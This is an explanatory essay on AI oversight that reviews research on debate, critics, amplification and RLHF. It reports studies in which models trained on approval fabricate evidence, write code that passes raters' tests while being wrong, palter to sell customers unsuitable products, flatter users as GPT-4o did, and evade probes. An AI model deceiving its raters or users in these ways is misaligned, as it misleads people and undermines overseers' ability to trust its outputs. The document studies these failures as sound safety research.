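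A critic helps the judge when it sees something the judge would have missed. In all five pairs, including the two where the critic didn't help, it was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough. This complicates the usual argument for evaluation, that checking is easier than doing.

Where critics helped, they mostly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. Judges made that mistake 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected right answers about as often as before. For training, this is the better kind of improvement, because approving a wrong answer reinforces it. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added almost nothing, which matches DeepMind's result with its normal judge but not with its weakened one.

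Five pairs are too few to separate the two conditions, which always held or failed together. Both were also correlated with general ability. After adding mathematics tests, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal described the pattern more simply in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, as a level of ability the judge has to reach before debate helps. Guan and Hou's small models barely learned to play the prover-estimator game, which suggests that the debaters may need some minimum ability too. The critic and judge in each pair came from the same developer, so the results can't show whether a critic from another developer would have noticed more.

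### A few fact checks can be worse than none

In a small experiment with no training, one researcher gave the judge a way to check claims. The experiment used 106 questions about three fictional continents, each divided into several states. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated each question three times, one defending the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Both debaters had a full description of the continent. The judge didn't, but it could ask another model whether the description supported particular statements.

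| Fact checks allowed | Dishonest side won, 70B judge | Dishonest side won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

With one or two checks, the larger judge was fooled more than four times as often as with none. Twenty checks seemed to solve the problem, but that result comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for the others.

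The larger judge mostly went wrong when the fact-checker rejected something that was essentially true. In one case the judge asked whether a body called the Directorate had paid a fine "without dispute", and the fact-checker said no, although the text said it had paid and didn't mention a dispute. The smaller judge usually went wrong by checking a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater and then trusting everything else that debater said. Better instructions might fix the first problem. The second is harder to fix, because a model trained against such a judge could learn to fill its argument with true statements that the judge is likely to check.

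*RLAC* avoids much of this by basing the reward on the result of a check. The critic names one specific fault, and it counts against the writer only if the check confirms it. With Wikipedia as the reference, one model needed about 77,000 checks to reach 88.9 per cent correct facts in the longer biographies, while a method that checked every fact needed 439,000 to reach 86.7. But when the researchers replaced the results of the checks with random ones, the model ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

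A model that grades work can also earn its reward while inventing faults. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes this risk in training a model to grade mathematical proofs. The grader's reward depended on matching experts' scores, so it could give a flawed proof the correct low mark while citing errors that weren't there. The developers trained another model to check whether the errors existed and whether they justified the mark, and used its verdict in the grader's training.

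Each of these checks relies on evidence that the critic's arguments can't change. A program either fails a test or doesn't, and a biography can be compared with an encyclopedia. But if a critic's objection is that a passenger forecast overestimates how many drivers will switch to a new line, nobody can look up the answer before the line opens. H′ could ask another copy of X whether the objection is sound, but that copy would have to judge the objection in the same way as X judged the forecast.

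## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead the people who judge them?

H could judge the critic's objection directly instead of leaving it to H′ and another copy of X. This helps only if people are harder to fool than models and remain so while a model trains on their approval. Developers often train chatbots on approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used in its book project, where a reward model stood in for the raters. Researchers have studied how this affects raters' judgement, but in individuals who judge whole answers, not in teams that divide up the judging.

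### More approval, same accuracy

A model can exploit a reward model in ways any person would spot, such as by writing gibberish that scores well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model also learns to fool real people. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote programs.

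The reward came from stand-ins for human raters. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on users' choices between chatbot answers. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Raters in a pilot study also relied on two or three simple tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between raters.

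People judged the answers only after training. 35 freelancers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' errors before | Raters' errors after | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
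|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. On the reading task, in the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance, but they were weak evaluators to begin with, not much better than chance.

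The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's answers. They used their full three minutes on the reading answers in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

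### How the answers became more convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the made-up evidence was plausible and the arguments were consistent. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might switch from defending one answer to defending the other. For a question about academic publishing, the trained model made up economic statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason to agree. It also picked out real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even raters who checked them.

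In programming, the trained model's wrong answers could pass all the tests a rater wrote, usually three to five, whereas the earlier model's wrong answers typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the problem's full test set and the earlier model's passed 58.3 per cent, but the rater recognised only the earlier model's program as wrong. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, with fewer separate functions. Raters who couldn't follow it had to rely on their tests, which the model had learned to pass.

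As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actually being correct instead. Accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled raters much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward causes the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

They also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3 per cent (guessing scores 50) at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. On the new models, the probe did little better than guessing. Hubinger hoped that inspectors could see inside a model that was exploiting its overseer. This result is evidence against one simple way of doing that, but better methods might still work.

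### Could the model have been honest?

The reading results have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the question, and about 88 per cent didn't, so the model usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passage at all, so they couldn't have identified the right answer either. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original code, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

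They then repeated the experiment with the chatbot-preference reward and made three changes:

- The model and the reward model both saw the full passage.
- A Llama 3.1 model, which can read much longer texts, replaced Llama 2.
- The model reasoned before it answered, and the reward model got better instructions.

Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that missing information fully explains the reward hacking, since the change of model or instructions was enough to remove it. They also counted only cases where accuracy fell, so their definition excludes a model that earns more reward at the same accuracy, which is what Wen and colleagues reported.

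Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because real raters don't have time to check long articles and many developers shorten texts to save computation. They also said they never instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone. Their reply is a fair defence of the claim that the deception was unintended, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect. The original paper didn't mention the shortened passages, and a developer who noticed them would probably fix them.

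The programming result seems more reliable. The model missed the end of about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment or test any of their models on people. Fluri has since argued, with Gupta, Nutter and colleagues in *Position* (2026), that many studies of misaligned AI need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions.

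The corrected experiment shows that training on approval can make a model much more accurate if the model can find the right answer and the evaluator can recognise it. But amplification deliberately recreates part of the original experiment's flaw when it decomposes a task. A person who judges one step of an argument without the source text is in much the same position as a reward model that never saw the passage. A model that has to answer without seeing the passage is less realistic, because amplification is meant for models that know more than their judges.

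### More time, better raters

Three minutes is very little time for these passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, and take most people around 15 minutes to read. Wen and colleagues based their limits of three and ten minutes on earlier studies. Raters who took more time would presumably have caught more invented quotations. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test raters of differing ability. The models were small by today's standards, which could matter in either direction, since a larger model can find more right answers but also argue better for wrong ones.

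Expert ratings aren't always reliable either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI answers about mental health. Their agreement on whether an answer respected proper boundaries was 0.087, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes do the most damage.

These experts seem to have applied different standards, which matters more than random disagreement would. A reward model trained on their scores would learn the quirks of individual raters along with real differences in quality. The study shows how uncertain such scores can be, but it did not train a model on them, so it doesn't show what happens when a model is optimized to score well.

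### A shop assistant that knew better

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They studied models that advise customers of an online shop. The customer wants a certain feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution, but can see only the prices of three products. The model can also see the products' features, except any that the descriptions leave out.

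The models came from the same group's earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025), which trained them to satisfy customers at the end of the conversation. A larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customers and chose which of two conversations it preferred, so no people took part in this training. The table shows how often the assistant said that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

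| What the assistant knew | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| The description doesn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The share of conversations with a perfect satisfaction score rose by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. Misleading language also increased. Unverified claims rose by 55.6 per cent, empty rhetoric by 39.8 per cent and vague hedges by 26.8 per cent. The largest increase, 57.8 per cent, was in paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant named the two that had one and recommended the cheaper, at $302. Afterwards it recommended a $268 vacuum cleaner, praising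 its price and bagless design and saying it "may meet your requirement", although the description didn't specify a HEPA filter.

After training, paltering was also the most harmful of the four. Its estimated harm to the customer nearly doubled, while the harm from unverified claims hardly changed. This is worrying for factored evaluation because a judge who checks a paltering answer one statement at a time may find nothing wrong with it.

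*Machine Bullshit* also offers a measure of how far a model's statements have come apart from what it knows:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a claim when asked about it directly and whether it makes the claim to the customer. The score is near 0 if the model always says what it thinks or always says the opposite, and near 1 if its statements are unrelated to what it thinks. Training raised the score by about 0.29. What the model told customers depended less on what it knew about the products, though it had not become confused about them. If this holds more widely, H could get a truthful answer about a claim in X's report by asking a copy of X directly. However, the claims in this test were very simple, and the training did not reward the direct answers.

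### Which raters were people?

Another model, o3-mini, labelled the misleading language. To check its labels, the researchers had 1,200 people assess answers from a broader set of conversations. People agreed with each other only slightly, but o3-mini matched the majority's view in 70 to 90 per cent of cases, and in every case where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. In another test, 300 people who saw o3-mini's reasoning mostly endorsed its labels, though the researchers warn that reading the reasoning probably swayed them.

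*RLHS* provides the direct evidence about customers. In its study, 200 people shopped using answers from trained models. Half used the model trained on immediate satisfaction, and half used one trained on ratings that the simulated customers gave after learning more about how their purchase had turned out. People decided whether to buy and rated the conversation. Buyers then found out whether the product met their needs, and everyone gave a second rating.

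| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A purchase that lacked the required feature scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0, so the first model's customers would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Yet people gave the two models almost the same rating at the end of the conversation. For the first model, those ratings did not correlate significantly with how good the choice was.

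So the behavior the model learned for winning approval from simulated customers also worked on real ones. The experiment's main weakness is that customers could not check what the assistant told them, which makes deception unusually easy. But the experiment does answer the objection to the reading experiment, because the model could have been honest here and sometimes had been before training.

### Flattery in a released product

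On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was sycophantic in that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation of the model's sycophancy, the company said GPT-4o gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" because it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Similarly, the ratings at the end of a conversation in the shop experiment did not reflect what came later.

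The case shows that this fault can occur in a model released by a large developer, not only in artificial experiments. It is weaker evidence about careful judges. Chandna and colleagues point out that users who rate a chatbot differ from people hired to assess answers. A user who clicks thumbs-up may just have enjoyed the reply, whereas H's job is to find out whether a forecast is right. OpenAI's account also includes no measurement of whether the flattery made users believe more false things.

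### Two persuaders instead of one

The most encouraging evidence about human judges comes from debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used hard questions about science-fiction stories, taken from the same reading test that Wen and colleagues used. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds, in front of judges who were not allowed to read it. When a debater quoted the story, a program checked the quotation word for word and marked it as verified or unverified.

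For comparison, the team tested consultancy, in which a judge could question a single model that defended the wrong answer half the time. Both arrangements had verified quotations and the same overall word limit.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two models debating | 88% | 76% |

People who could read the story had scored 89 per cent on these hard questions in earlier work, so the judges, who hadn't read it, came fairly close. Khan and colleagues did expect readers to score higher on their selection, which left out ambiguous questions. The judges also had a better sense of how likely they were to be right after a debate than after a consultancy.

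Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. The judges in this part of the experiment were models, so it's less certain that people would respond the same way.

In consultancy, a more persuasive consultant makes the judge more accurate when the consultant is right and less accurate when the consultant is wrong. The judge's overall accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. Suppose a mediocre consultant wins 80 per cent of the time when right and 40 per cent when wrong. The judge's accuracy is then (80 + 60) ÷ 2 = 70 per cent. If a better consultant wins 95 per cent when right and 75 per cent when wrong, accuracy falls to (95 + 25) ÷ 2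 = 60 per cent. If a consultant always wins, accuracy is 50 per cent, because the judge accepts every answer.

In a debate, both sides become more persuasive together, so what matters is the difference between them. Khan and colleagues rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, which gives

chance that the right answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−A/400))

where A is how many more points a debater has when defending the right answer than its opponent has when defending the wrong one. If both gain 300 points, nothing changes. An advantage of 200 points gives the right answer a 76 per cent chance, and 350 points gives it 88. In the experiment this advantage grew as the debaters improved. A likely reason is that the story contains more real quotations in favour of the right answer, and a better debater is better at finding them and at exposing a quotation taken out of context.

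This explanation also implies that opposition may help less, or not at all, if the judge can't verify any evidence or if neither side can find the flaw in an argument. When researchers trained critics against AI judges, some critics learned to condemn correct answers. Choosing the best of 16 arguments is a far weaker search than such training, and Khan and colleagues never trained their debaters on the human judges' verdicts. In their debates, one side always had the right answer, whereas in training both sides might be wrong.

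Debate explains only part of the difference between Wen's raters and Khan's judges. Khan's judges also had no strict time limit, had passed a selection test and could trust the verified quotations. Even in consultancy, with a single persuader, they were right 78 per cent of the time. The ten-point gain from consultancy to debate is a fairer estimate of what an opponent adds.

### Judges who each see only a part

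Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people judge through a decomposed system while a model is trained on their verdicts. Ought's judges saw single steps of an argument, but no model was trained on their verdicts. OpenAI's raters helped train a model while relying on its earlier summaries, but the researchers did not measure whether training made the raters easier to mislead.

It is hard to predict from existing evidence what effect dividing up the judging would have. A person who sees only one step is less exposed to a persuasive argument as a whole. But they also lose the surrounding text that would reveal an invented statistic or a misleading omission, and they may rely too much on what copies of the model tell them about that text.

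One obstacle is the time human judging takes. Wen and colleagues trained their reading model on 8,525 questions. At three minutes per answer, one person would need about 426 hours to judge a single answer to every question. If ten people each spent three minutes on a different part of every answer, they would need over 4,200 hours in total, and reinforcement learning usually needs many answers per question. By comparison, the human judging took 150 hours in Wen's experiment and more than a thousand in Khan's.

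A less labor-intensive version would collect verdicts from a divided team once, train a reward model to imitate them, and then test whether a model trained with that reward model fools the team. Researchers could use questions with known answers to compare the team with equally skilled people who judge whole answers. This would test whether a model learns to exploit people who judge in parts, but not whether their standards change over many rounds of working with it, because they would be absent while it learned.

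## Could people inside the system come to mislead themselves?

A model trained on approval can learn to mislead the people who judge it. But people in an amplified team could also go wrong even if every copy of the model works honestly. They might pass on whatever sounds most compelling, shield their own answers from criticism, or face questions so strange that their judgement fails. Hubinger hoped that in HCH, the ideal tree of people, all optimisation would come from deliberate choices. Critics have argued, mostly in online discussions, that it would come from other sources too.

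### Messages that travel well

The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects HCH to have many of the problems of large organisations. In his example, someone far down the tree ignores the assigned question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, followed by an argument. If the argument is compelling, the reader one level up passes it on, and so does the next. A reader who receives several such messages is likely to pass on the most compelling one. A huge tree produces a huge number of these messages, so the one that reaches the top may be the most compelling of them all, whether or not it is true.

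Even if everyone in the tree means well, the effect is much like asking a model for thousands of answers and keeping the one that scores highest, though nobody set out to run a search.

A simple calculation shows when this becomes a problem. Suppose each person consults b others, a share p of the people at the bottom write a compelling falsehood, and each reader above them accepts it and passes it on with probability s. With d levels of readers, the average number of falsehoods that get all the way through is

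p × (b × s)^d

Suppose each person has ten assistants, who produce one falsehood per thousand answers. If readers pass on half of the falsehoods they see, an average of 0.125 get through three levels of readers, and about 16 get through six. If readers pass on only 5 per cent, the average is 1/8,000 with three levels and 1/64,000 with six. Extra levels help when the share of falsehoods that readers pass on, s, is below 1/b, where b is the number of assistants per person, because readers then filter falsehoods out faster than the larger tree produces them. In this example the threshold is 10 per cent, and above it each extra level lets more falsehoods through.

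Copies of one person also filter messages less well than a mixed group does. If each person has a one-in-ten chance of believing a message, it will convince all five members of a mixed group one time in 100,000 if they judge independently, but all five copies of one person one time in ten if the copies react identically. Real copies would see the message in different contexts, so the actual rate for them is probably between these two.

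Distillation can then make the falsehood permanent, because in the next round a single copy of X may produce it without anyone further down having to write it.

### What could slow the selection down

One participant in the discussion suspected that HCH was vulnerable mainly because its members rarely test anything, and asked about a tree of people who work in a science lab and can run experiments on many of their subquestions. Wentworth said this would make him much more optimistic. In the calculation above, a test that exposes 80 per cent of falsehoods at each level would cut s from 50 to 10 per cent, and the number of falsehoods that get through would stop growing with the size of the tree. But some subquestions, such as how many people will ride a new transit line, can't be tested in time.

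Another suggestion was to spend 90 or even 99 per cent of the tree's effort on supervision, such as designing incentives and training people to reason well. Copies are easy to add, so a tree could do far more of this than a company can. Wentworth replied that the people in the tree would have to work out how to do this themselves, and that the task looked about as hard as making AI safe.

Careful people might avoid the problem by watching for it. Wentworth thought that a society of copies of himself probably would, but he distrusted this thought because most people probably believe the same about themselves and most of them are probably wrong.

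The argument is persuasive about how selection could happen but doesn't establish how strong it would be. That depends on how often readers pass on compelling falsehoods compared with plain truths, which nobody seems to have measured in a tree. Ought's judges tended to believe what they read, which is a bad sign. But in the debates run by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. The strength of selection may depend largely on whether someone in the tree has a reason to argue against the message.

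### Protecting one's own answer

Wentworth also expects people in the tree to protect their answers out of habit. They would tend to leave out evidence against what they had said, avoid tests they might fail, and blame mistakes on someone else's part of the work. This is the closest human equivalent of reward hacking. In a tree with three levels, for example, H is at the top and wants to know whether a transit line is worth building. Maya has to forecast the number of passengers, and she asks Ben what share of the area's 50,000 drivers would switch to the line.

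1. Ben finds a survey in which 20 per cent of drivers say they would switch, and writes this down as his answer. He then finds a count from a similar line elsewhere, where only 8 per cent did. He decides that the other city is too different to mention.
2. Maya calculates that 10,000 drivers will switch. She could try the same method on an existing line, where the true number is known, but she suspects the result would look bad and tells herself there isn't time.
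3. An outside check later puts the number nearer 4,000, and H asks what went wrong. Maya says she relied on Ben's figure. Ben says Maya asked about drivers' intentions, not what they would do.

H never learns that both of them had reason to doubt the forecast. Each made an answer look better to the person above them without making it more accurate, as a model does when it raises S without raising T. But no training pushed them to do this, and both may have done it without noticing.

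The habit also strengthens the selection for compelling messages. An answer is more convincing without the evidence against it, so people pass it further up the tree. Someone who shifts blame successfully keeps the trust of the people above, and H may then replace the wrong part of the process. H′ may also learn from people with this habit to leave out the same things.

### Would copies of one person have office politics?

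Dai doubted that lessons from real organisations carry over to HCH. Employees have different interests, so each gains by claiming credit and avoiding blame. In economic theories, most of the inefficiency of firms and markets comes from such differences. Copies of H all want the same thing. They also cost nothing in the ideal version, so the tree doesn't need to economise on coordinators as a company does. Dai asked how anyone could know, from experience of real organisations, which problems would remain. Christiano and colleagues had made a similar point in 2018.

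Wentworth answered from his experience at start-ups of about 20 people. Nearly everyone there seemed to share the same aim and few were trying to game who got credit, but they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought that people conceal and shift blame partly by reflex, and that a copy of a person would have the same reflexes.

Another participant described a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another completely to report their exposure honestly, but still spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They eventually replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and negotiated far less. They had always had much the same aims, but had struggled to find out how much each activity mattered to someone else.

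Dai thought that work of this kind mattered less in a tree with unlimited free labour, though he was sceptical of HCH for other reasons. His objection seems right about ordinary office politics but weaker against reflexes, which don't need a motive. However, the evidence for those reflexes in this discussion was one person's impression of a few companies.

The objection also applies best to the ideal tree. A real project might bring back the incentives that Dai had ruled out, for example by paying contractors more when the person above accepts their answers. Approval-based amplification gives its models a similar incentive.

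### Questions unlike any the person has met

Dai himself was concerned about what he called human safety problems. A program that recognises ordinary photographs may fail badly on pictures unlike those it trained on, and people can design adversarial examples, inputs that exploit its weaknesses. Dai suspected that human values have the same fault. He thought people probably behave sensibly only in a small range of situations, whose limits are hard to define, and behave badly in much of the surrounding range.

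Even an AI system that sincerely wants to help could lead people out of this region. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or offer pleasures as hard to resist as social media but much stronger. If it tries many things to find out what people like most, it could in effect be searching for inputs on which their values fail. People might also ask it for moral arguments and get some that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Security amplification would have to deal with this danger too.

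To show how little instinct helps in strange cases, Dai imagined a computer game in which creatures who seem to be conscious have accidentally evolved. May the player switch it off? Does it matter if the player saves the game first but never intends to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game? Leaving the game running may not be the safe choice, because it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere.

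Amplification could itself create unfamiliar questions. H has probably thought before about whether a faster commute is worth a year of construction noise. But when the team splits up the question and hides the details behind pointers, one copy of H may have to decide whether #1 matters more than #2 while knowing almost nothing about either. Someone who judges the whole question well may still judge fragments like this poorly.

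A reader asked how a person's values could be wrong when those values are the standard an AI system should meet. Dai replied that values may only make sense within the small region and give more or less random answers outside it, and that it doesn't seem right to treat random answers as what someone really wants. This matters for reward hacking because T, the true quality of an answer, partly depends on H's values. If H's reactions to a strange case are random, there may be no T to compare the score with until someone works out what H would think after careful reflection.

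### Can people notice when they are out of their depth?

Shah thought the comparison with image classifiers was weaker than it looked. He expected people's quick value judgements to be horribly wrong outside familiar settings, but he thought people could also reason explicitly and should often be able to notice that something strange was going on. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which humans evolved, whereas image classifiers fail on adversarial examples very close to their training data.

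Another commenter trusted instinct more than reasoning. A grand theory of society may imply that killing a class of people would bring about a golden age, and a gut feeling that this is wrong may stop someone from acting on it. Dai came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree. But one can override the other, or both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want. He thought the success of cults and conspiracy theories showed that people can get past both checks, and he expected the checks to fail more often against a stronger search. Shah agreed, on balance, that some arguments are probably persuasive and wrong.

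There is little hard evidence on whether people inside the system could come to mislead themselves. A comment on *ironing out the squiggles*, a post about adversarial examples, cites work on "perceptual wormholes" as a sign that people aren't fully robust to such inputs either. But that work concerns errors of perception, which are very different from errors about what matters.

Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs and that deliberating well is hard. He described his disagreement with Dai as a mild, quantitative disagreement about how important the problem is and how much progress extra work would bring. He prioritized building AI that tries to do what its users want, an area where he thought he had a particular advantage.

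He also distinguished between the people who help train the system and the users it later serves. Nobody can replace a user with a better-trained one, so protecting users' values requires other methods, such as learning more about what corrupts them. But he thought it essential to deal with the weaknesses of the people who help train the system. Training could remove some of these weaknesses, but most would remain permanently, and the system would have to tolerate them. So when he gave priority to other work, he mostly had users in mind, and he and Dai agree that H's weaknesses as an overseer need to be addressed.

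### Raters who see the AI's verdict

No published experiment appears to test any of these arguments in a tree of people. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from individuals making judgments with help from an AI system that is sometimes wrong but isn't trying to deceive them.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). An AI fact-checker got 87.7 per cent right, and people working alone got 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it got only 60.5 per cent right, while a majority vote of the human raters got 71.3 per cent. These are the cases where a developer would most want a person's opinion.

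The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict along with the evidence judged up to 86 per cent of these uncertain sentences correctly when the fact-checker was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters who had no help, even though the interface had warned them that it could be wrong.

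Showing raters only search results and selected quotations worked better. When the fact-checker was right, these raters scored 79.3 per cent, compared with 71.3 for raters without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0, compared with 61.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The system then used its own verdict when its confidence was high and a majority vote of evidence-assisted raters when it wasn't, and scored 91.3 per cent overall. H might therefore do better to ask copies of X for evidence about a forecast rather than their opinion of it.

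One result counts against the fear that people's standards must decline over time. As the pool of raters got more practice, their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. By then, seeing the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the fact-checker's full output, including its confidence, made them less accurate than working unaided. The researchers conclude that developers would have to keep adapting the help to the raters' skill.

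### Fewer corrections where they matter

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, used a form of help that looks more like amplification. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was lying and whether an agent's plan was unsafe. In one version, Gemini split each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. It then combined the results for the person to review. In another, Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

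| Kind of help | All questions, without help | All questions, with help | Questions the model got wrong, without help | Questions the model got wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Split into subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. For every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Raters without help answered about 127 of those correctly, and raters with help about 71. Raters with help made up the difference on questions Sonnet got right, where a developer could have used Sonnet's answer anyway. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent with possible answers and 84.9 per cent with subtasks.

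Splitting the task didn't protect people's independence, partly because it left them so little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini answered 96 per cent of the subtasks, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it answered all of them, so people were mostly reviewing its work. Offering a list of alternative answers did little to protect their independence either. On one set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11 per cent of the people who chose from the list picked the right one, even though nobody had told them which was the favourite.

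Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational, so they don't prove that the help caused the drop. The researchers also judged the model by answers it gave separately, which may differ from the advice a particular rater saw. Still, the pattern appeared with both kinds of help, and it fits the DeepMind results.

It also bears on why amplification keeps a person in the loop. The mistakes of two different models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with only 0.41 between people and models, so an unaided person adds information that another model doesn't. H loses some of this advantage by reading X's answer before forming an opinion. The advantage may be small to begin with. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, and combining human and AI judgements raised accuracy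 by 0.4 points over the AI alone.

### Research that finds nothing wrong

People may also trust a wrong answer more after trying to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants rated how likely each of two answers was to be right, read GPT-4's answer, rated them again, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

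Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when it was right, so the research was of some use. But they were right 74 per cent of the time, and would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted every answer unread. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, but these brought no improvement. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

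Many participants said they trusted the answer more because they had found nothing to contradict it. This is partly reasonable. Suppose someone is 75 per cent sure of an answer and expects research to turn up a contradiction for 30 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. Finding no contradiction should raise their confidence to about 80 per cent, and finding one should lower it to about 33 per cent. Their average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 66 per cent. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people overestimated how often their research would expose a mistake.

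H could easily do the same. H might ask several copies of X to look for faults in a forecast, hear of none, and feel entitled to trust it. Whether that trust is justified depends on how many faults the copies would have found if there had been any.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people who chatted with a model did better than both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who exchanged none did best. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't, though this isn't conclusive because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. That strategy raises accuracy while people still know things the model doesn't, but it gives them no way to catch the model's mistakes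 on questions they can't answer themselves.

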